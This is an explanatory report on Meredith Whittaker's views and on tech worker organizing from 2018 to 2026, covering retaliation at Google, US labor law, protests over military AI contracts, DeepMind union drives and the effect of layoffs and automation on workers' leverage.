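The worker protections on her list support her other three requests, because a company that must assess its own system has a reason to leave out the worst uses, and often only its employees would know. In 2018, the AI Now Institute had recommended that technology companies protect objectors and whistleblowers. In her testimony, Whittaker asked the state to protect them instead. A law would bind companies, which can withdraw their own policies whenever they like.

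In its 2018 recommendations, the institute also called for more funding for lawsuits, labor organizing and community groups, arguing that the people most at risk from AI are often the least able to contest it. It did not say who should pay. It preferred to give more power to the agencies that already oversee fields such as health and education rather than create a national AI safety body.

A year later, the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), which Whittaker co-wrote, gave more attention to the people AI is used on. It examined how companies use AI to manage and control their workers.

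By 2025 the AI Now Institute had put more emphasis on worker organizing, making it one of five strategies in the roadmap at the end of *Artificial Power*. The others were campaigns on the economic harms of AI, strict rules that put the burden of proof on companies, broader alliances, and public-interest innovation that does not center on AI. Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote the labor section as a guest contribution, so it is not a statement of Whittaker's views.

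Most of Dehlendorf's examples of success come from outside the technology industry. Nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of a program that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. A public-sector union in Pennsylvania agreed with the governor to create a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. These workers already had unions, and they knew from their jobs where the software went wrong.

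Whittaker's campaigns at Google tried to stop a technology at its source, which could protect people wherever it might have been used. Nurses can win safeguards in their own hospital, but the company that makes the software can still sell it to another. Dehlendorf would like to see more campaigns like Whittaker's because the people who build and train AI systems have a lot of power. But she concedes that union membership in the technology sector is negligible and that nobody has seriously tried to organize it at scale.

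### The dispute over extinction risk

In the week before Whittaker's interview with Context, more than 350 AI executives, researchers and professors signed a statement asking policymakers to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among them. Whittaker objected that such predictions overshadow the harms AI is already causing. She pointed to the work of Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who had documented racial bias in facial recognition more than five years earlier.

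Her complaint is partly about whose suffering counts. The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, which discusses her interview with Slate, describes her contrast between marginalized people whom AI is harming now and powerful people whom it might harm one day. Her complaint is also about power, because a warning about what a future machine might do can leave the companies building it in charge, and even make them look like the natural experts on controlling it. The 2023 statement fits this criticism well, since it asked for no specific limit on any company.

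People who take extinction risk seriously can accept much of what Whittaker says about companies and still reject her conclusion. They reply that if AI could kill everyone, the harm would fall on marginalized people too, and preventing it would require strict limits on the firms she wants to restrain. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) adds a strategic argument. It models the opposition to AI companies as a movement that the industry can split more easily when members neglect their future well-being in favor of the present. By that reasoning, critics who dismiss future risks help the companies. The paper's evidence comes from history, chiefly military conflicts and corporations' public-relations battles with movements that opposed them, and from statements by AI-industry leaders that are consistent with the model. This evidence makes the tactic plausible but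 doesn't show that dividing critics has worked for AI companies. The argument applies equally to people who dismiss present harms, since they also divide the movement.

The two sides disagree about how likely extinction is, and Whittaker's points about attention and motive can't settle that, because an executive may have a selfish reason to give a true warning. But the two sides have similar views of what drives the companies. The AI Now Institute's *Critics raise alarm over Big Tech’s most powerful tools* quotes Whittaker as saying, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue". Someone worried about extinction could say the same with "safety" in place of "ethics". Worker pressure can serve either concern, and in 2026 employees of AI companies signed open letters about the pace of AI development.

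### From labor to privacy

Since becoming president of Signal, Whittaker has publicly emphasized privacy more. She told Context in 2023 that services which don't harvest their users' data could help curb the power of the big AI developers. By 2025 she was warning about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across several apps. At the SXSW festival that March, she gave the example of an agent that books a concert and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and would probably send much of that data to a company's servers.

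Whittaker still argues that a few companies gain power by gathering data. But to defend against AI agents, she proposes limiting what software can read, and an app's developers can do some of that without a union or a petition.

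## Retaliation and the record of worker pressure since 2018

On April 22, 2019, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who had both helped organize the Google Walkout less than six months earlier, posted an internal letter accusing Google of retaliation. An employer retaliates when it punishes workers for speaking out or organizing, for example by demoting, reassigning or dismissing them. If companies can retaliate freely, most workers will find it too dangerous to apply the kind of pressure Whittaker recommends.

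### The 2019 dispute

Google disbanded an outside council on AI ethics after employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker wrote that soon afterward the company told her that her role would change dramatically, and that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at the AI Now Institute (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

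Stapleton had worked at Google for almost 12 years and worked in marketing at YouTube. She wrote that managers told her two months after the Walkout that they would demote her, take away half the people who reported to her and drop a project they had already approved. She complained to human resources and to her vice president. After that, she said, her manager ignored her and gave her work to others, and the company told her to take medical leave although she wasn't sick. Management investigated and reversed the demotion only after her lawyer contacted Google.

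Google replied, "There has been no retaliation here", and said it commonly reassigned people and reorganized teams as the business changed. When Stapleton left in June, the company said its employee relations staff had investigated her claims and found no evidence of retaliation. By the time Whittaker left in July, four of the seven Walkout organizers had gone.

A routine reorganization could explain a change in Whittaker's duties more easily than it could explain why she had to give up her work at an outside institute. Google reversed Stapleton's demotion, which suggests that it had no pressing need to demote her, though a company may also reverse a defensible decision to avoid a lawsuit. The departures prove little by themselves, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Google's finding also carries limited weight because the company was judging itself, one of the practices the Walkout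 had protested.

Retaliation can damage a campaign even if nobody loses a job. An organizer removed from her team and project loses daily contact with the people she might recruit, and her colleagues see what happened to her. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat organizing as building relationships at work and employer resistance as trying to break them. Nearly half of workers in the United States say they would vote for a union, yet few in the private sector belong to one. The researchers cite labor research that attributes this gap to retaliation and other union busting. They studied Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, so their cases offer little direct evidence about engineers.

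Employers can also restrict the ways workers communicate with each other. By December 2019, Google's executives had ended weekly all-staff meetings, restricted access to internal documents and discouraged political discussion in the office, according to Fortune (2019). The Maven campaign had spread through an internal post and questions at those meetings. Changes like these don't single anyone out, so there is no individual victim to bring a complaint. In 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, alleged in a letter that WIRED reviewed that Google had shut down or altered internal chat channels and reprimanded employees who tried to get around the restrictions.

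### What US labor law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to organize and to act together for "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board, or NLRB, enforces the act. Workers don't need a union to have these rights. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* cites a 1962 Supreme Court ruling in favor of nonunion workers who had walked out because their workplace was too cold.

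Harassment and pay are working conditions, so the National Labor Relations Act protected protests over them, including much of the Walkout. But the act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so it may not have covered Stapleton, who managed a team. Under a 1939 Supreme Court ruling, it also doesn't protect workers who seize their employer's premises.

Protests about a company's products are harder to bring under labor law's protection. The law's protection for "mutual aid or protection" can extend to issues beyond a worker's own workplace. In *Eastex v. NLRB*, a paper company had stopped employees from distributing a newsletter about a state "right-to-work" law and the federal minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the employees in 1978 because both subjects affected them as employees. An engineer who objects to how a customer will treat migrants has a weaker claim to be defending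 employees' interests.

Google fired five workers in late 2019 after a series of protests. A year later, NLRB officials filed a complaint accusing the company of illegally spying on and interrogating workers, according to Axios' *U.S. labor board says Google spied on, illegally fired workers* (2020). Google defended its conduct as a matter of information security. The complaint covered the firing of Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers but omitted Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Those three had protested against Google's work with the border patrol, and the agency's general counsel considered this unprotected, according to Common Dreams (2020).

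President Biden then fired the general counsel, a Trump appointee, as Gizmodo recounted. In May 2021 the acting replacement concluded that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing the other three and moved to add them to the complaint, according to Tech Newsday's *Google ‘arguably violated’ Law By Firing Workers, Says NLRB* (2021). This conclusion followed a change of official, with no change in the statute or the facts, so employees who protest against a contract can't know in advance whether the law will protect them.

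Workers who object to a contract may do better by linking it to their own safety. In 2026, Google employees who petitioned over immigration enforcement asked the company to protect them from federal agents at work and to disclose its contracts. One organizer told Tech Policy Press that the campaign was "a labor issue and an ethics concern".

Winning a case may not change much either. Speed Matters, a union publication, reports in *Google engineers fired for workplace activism file NLRB complaint* that a 2019 settlement required Google to post notices reminding employees of their rights. Two months later, Google fired the engineers who went on to file the complaint.

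### Fewer protests in the newspapers

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, tried to measure how tech workers' activism had changed. Abdalla searched an archive of US newspapers going back to the 1980s for actions by employees at Google and Microsoft. Of 11,859 articles, 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions. The count included individual acts, such as resigning or leaking a document, as well as collective ones.

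Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions. Petitions, forum discussions and similar internal protests made up another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was the working environment, including pay and employment status, at 28%. War and Palestine together accounted for 14% and sexual harassment for 10%, so about a quarter of the actions concerned the subjects of Whittaker's two campaigns.

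Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may be the reason, but acknowledges that newspapers may have reported fewer protests. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It covers only two companies, and a simple count gives one engineer's resignation the same weight as a walkout by 20,000 people. The search ended in March 2025, before the organizing of 2026.

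Abdalla also argues that worker campaigns now succeed less often because companies have adapted, by retaliating more and by signing contracts that rule out termination under worker pressure. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure success rates or employers' responses. Such a clause would also block only some demands. It could have prevented Google from canceling Maven early, as the 2018 letter asked, but not from letting the contract expire, as Google did.

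### What became of the 2018 gains

Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, became its main software supplier. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

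The Maven letter's signatories had warned that the military could put the technology to lethal uses, and they were right. They succeeded in keeping their own work out of the program, which is what a conscientious objector wants, and may have slowed it down, but they could not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier to build the technology.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it had said it would not pursue, ending a promise not to build weapons that had lasted less than seven years. Google's old principles had allowed other military work, but one of the 2026 petitioners told Tech Policy Press that they had banned all military use and that workers could bring them back.

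In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons targeting or domestic surveillance. Lazare's *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* describes how the Pentagon dropped a $200 million contract and tried to stop its other contractors from doing business with the company. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In April Google announced its own classified AI contract with the Pentagon.

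Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, had tried to prevent that contract through persuasion. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, a direct message to the chief executive, and a proposed framework that nobody evaluated. This is one person's account, but it closely resembles Whittaker's experience of trying persuasion before 2018.

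Employees who protested more disruptively lost their jobs. In April 2024 workers held sit-ins at several Google offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government and military. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired 28 workers and then about 20 more. The fired workers took their case to the labor board (Quartz, *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*).

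Comparing this with 2018 exaggerates how much Google had hardened, because few employers would respond as mildly to an office sit-in as to a letter. The Microsoft case is more telling. In October 2024 Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed organized a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired both, and Nasr told Lazare that he got the call the next day. The company said it respected employees' right to express their views but expected them to follow its policies and not disrupt the business.

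Yet the campaign at Microsoft also won a concession. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The campaigners called the decision insufficient because other military customers kept their services. The protests and the journalists' investigation both put pressure on Microsoft, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. Still, the decision shows that a large company could make a concession over a military customer even after firing the people who demanded it.

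### New organizing in 2025 and 2026

Firings have not ended tech worker organizing. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 organizers, including engineers, customer support staff and logistics workers, from 28 US workplaces. Their employers had fired organizers and cut off their channels of communication. One company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of a union campaign. Another offered every employee money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. Workers on H-1B visas, which depend on their employer, risked deportation as well as unemployment.

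The organizers also described gains, including higher pay, better healthcare, job security and limits on intrusive monitoring. Many of them cared about military and police uses of technology, but the victories in the study concerned working conditions. The researchers recruited partly through the Tech Workers Coalition and spoke only to organizers, so their interviews show what organizing can achieve but not how often it succeeds. Three of the four researchers had taken part in union campaigns, and they withheld some findings that employers might use against unions.

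Several campaigns followed in 2026. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) covers those at Oracle and Meta, and Tech Policy Press interviewed two people who signed the petition at Google.

| Campaign | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees' petition on immigration enforcement, early 2026, 1,500 signatures | A statement from management on the violence workers faced, a question session on government contracts, protection for all staff, and disclosure and limits on uses for state violence | No response by mid-March |
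| Letter from laid-off Oracle workers, April 2026, more than 600 signatures | Higher severance pay and longer health coverage | Oracle said it would accept only individual letters, and those changed nothing |
| Meta employees' petition, May 2026, more than 1,600 signatures | An end to recording employees' computer use to train AI | In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time |

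The campaign at DeepMind has gone furthest toward a lasting organization. On May 5, staff in the UK asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports the CWU as saying that the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists more specific demands: a restored ban on AI weapons and mass-surveillance tools, independent ethics oversight, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some reports said the staff had voted to unionize, but Google told Fortune (2026) that no such vote had taken place.

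Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on November 12 they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A CWU officer said Google had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith.

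The law would require Google to respect the result of a union ballot, but not necessarily to negotiate over weapons. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a pro-labor newsletter, says DeepMind maintains that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that view prevails, staff could win their union and still have no legal right to bargain over the issue that led them to form it.

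A resignation may have produced a quicker result. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer and union supporter, quit in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Liguori then published the lab's employment contract, which barred researchers from ever disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company now plans to change that clause. After a new UK law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

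More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter persuaded them. By early December, Congress had passed no law regulating the most advanced AI. Because the signatories addressed the government, the letter provides little evidence about whether a company would give up a profitable project at its employees' request.

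Bansal and Steinhorn do not quote Whittaker on the campaigns they cover, so any match with her views is an inference. The demands at DeepMind resemble her 2019 requests for a union and for protection of conscientious objectors. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to compare with her views, because she distrusts warnings about future AI when executives issue them, but this one came from employees asking for a way to slow their own industry.

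### Layoffs, automation and leverage

Until about 2022, an engineer who disliked an employer's conduct could easily find another job. The organizers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine say in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) that rising interest rates and a deliberate reaction against employee activism ended that mobility. They estimate that organizing reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025. Bansal reported in June 2026 that technology companies had laid off close to 400,000 people since the start of 2025.

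Layoffs can destroy a campaign whether or not the employer intends it. Twitter employees were quietly building majority support for a union when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The first round of layoffs cut half the workforce and fell heavily on teams that included union organizers, according to Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026). The staff directory also went offline, which made it harder to find those who remained.

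AI also makes engineers easier to replace because it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A manager whose engineer refuses a task can often give it to a colleague working with AI, or to an AI agent. AI weakens the threat that a company will fall behind its rivals when engineers stop work, because a smaller staff can keep writing the software. Even without full automation, stopping work may not put enough pressure on a company. Jacobin notes that the New York Times Tech Guild's well-organized strike on Election Day failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations.

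Liguori takes the opposite view about researchers at the leading labs, telling Steinhorn that AI systems "need continuous maintenance" and that their makers can't risk strikes. Current DeepMind employees said the company worried about losing people and had not had layoffs in years. They have an interest in believing this, and no strike has tested it, but a few hundred scarce researchers plausibly have more leverage than thousands of ordinary programmers. That leverage may not last, and the same employees want a union now, before companies can claim that automation can replace researchers too.

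Workers can still put pressure on a company by exposing a secret contract, even if automation makes them easy to replace. But if AI lets the company carry out a project with a smaller team, fewer people will know about it, and managers will find it easier to staff it with people who don't object.

Job insecurity has also given engineers more reason to organize. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that conversations about organizing had doubled in a year. Redwine said organizers no longer have to convince engineers that they are workers, only that the risk is worth taking. Few have joined unions so far. Steinhorn cites government figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are union members.

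The new recruits are worried first about their own jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union is asking Google to offer voluntary exit packages before it forces anyone out, to end quotas for performance ratings, and to protect workers on visas. Freedman expects "more powerful demands" to come later. Starting with job security has a practical advantage because US law protects protests over working conditions more clearly than protests over products. But the union risks never getting beyond such demands, as happened in the postwar auto industry.
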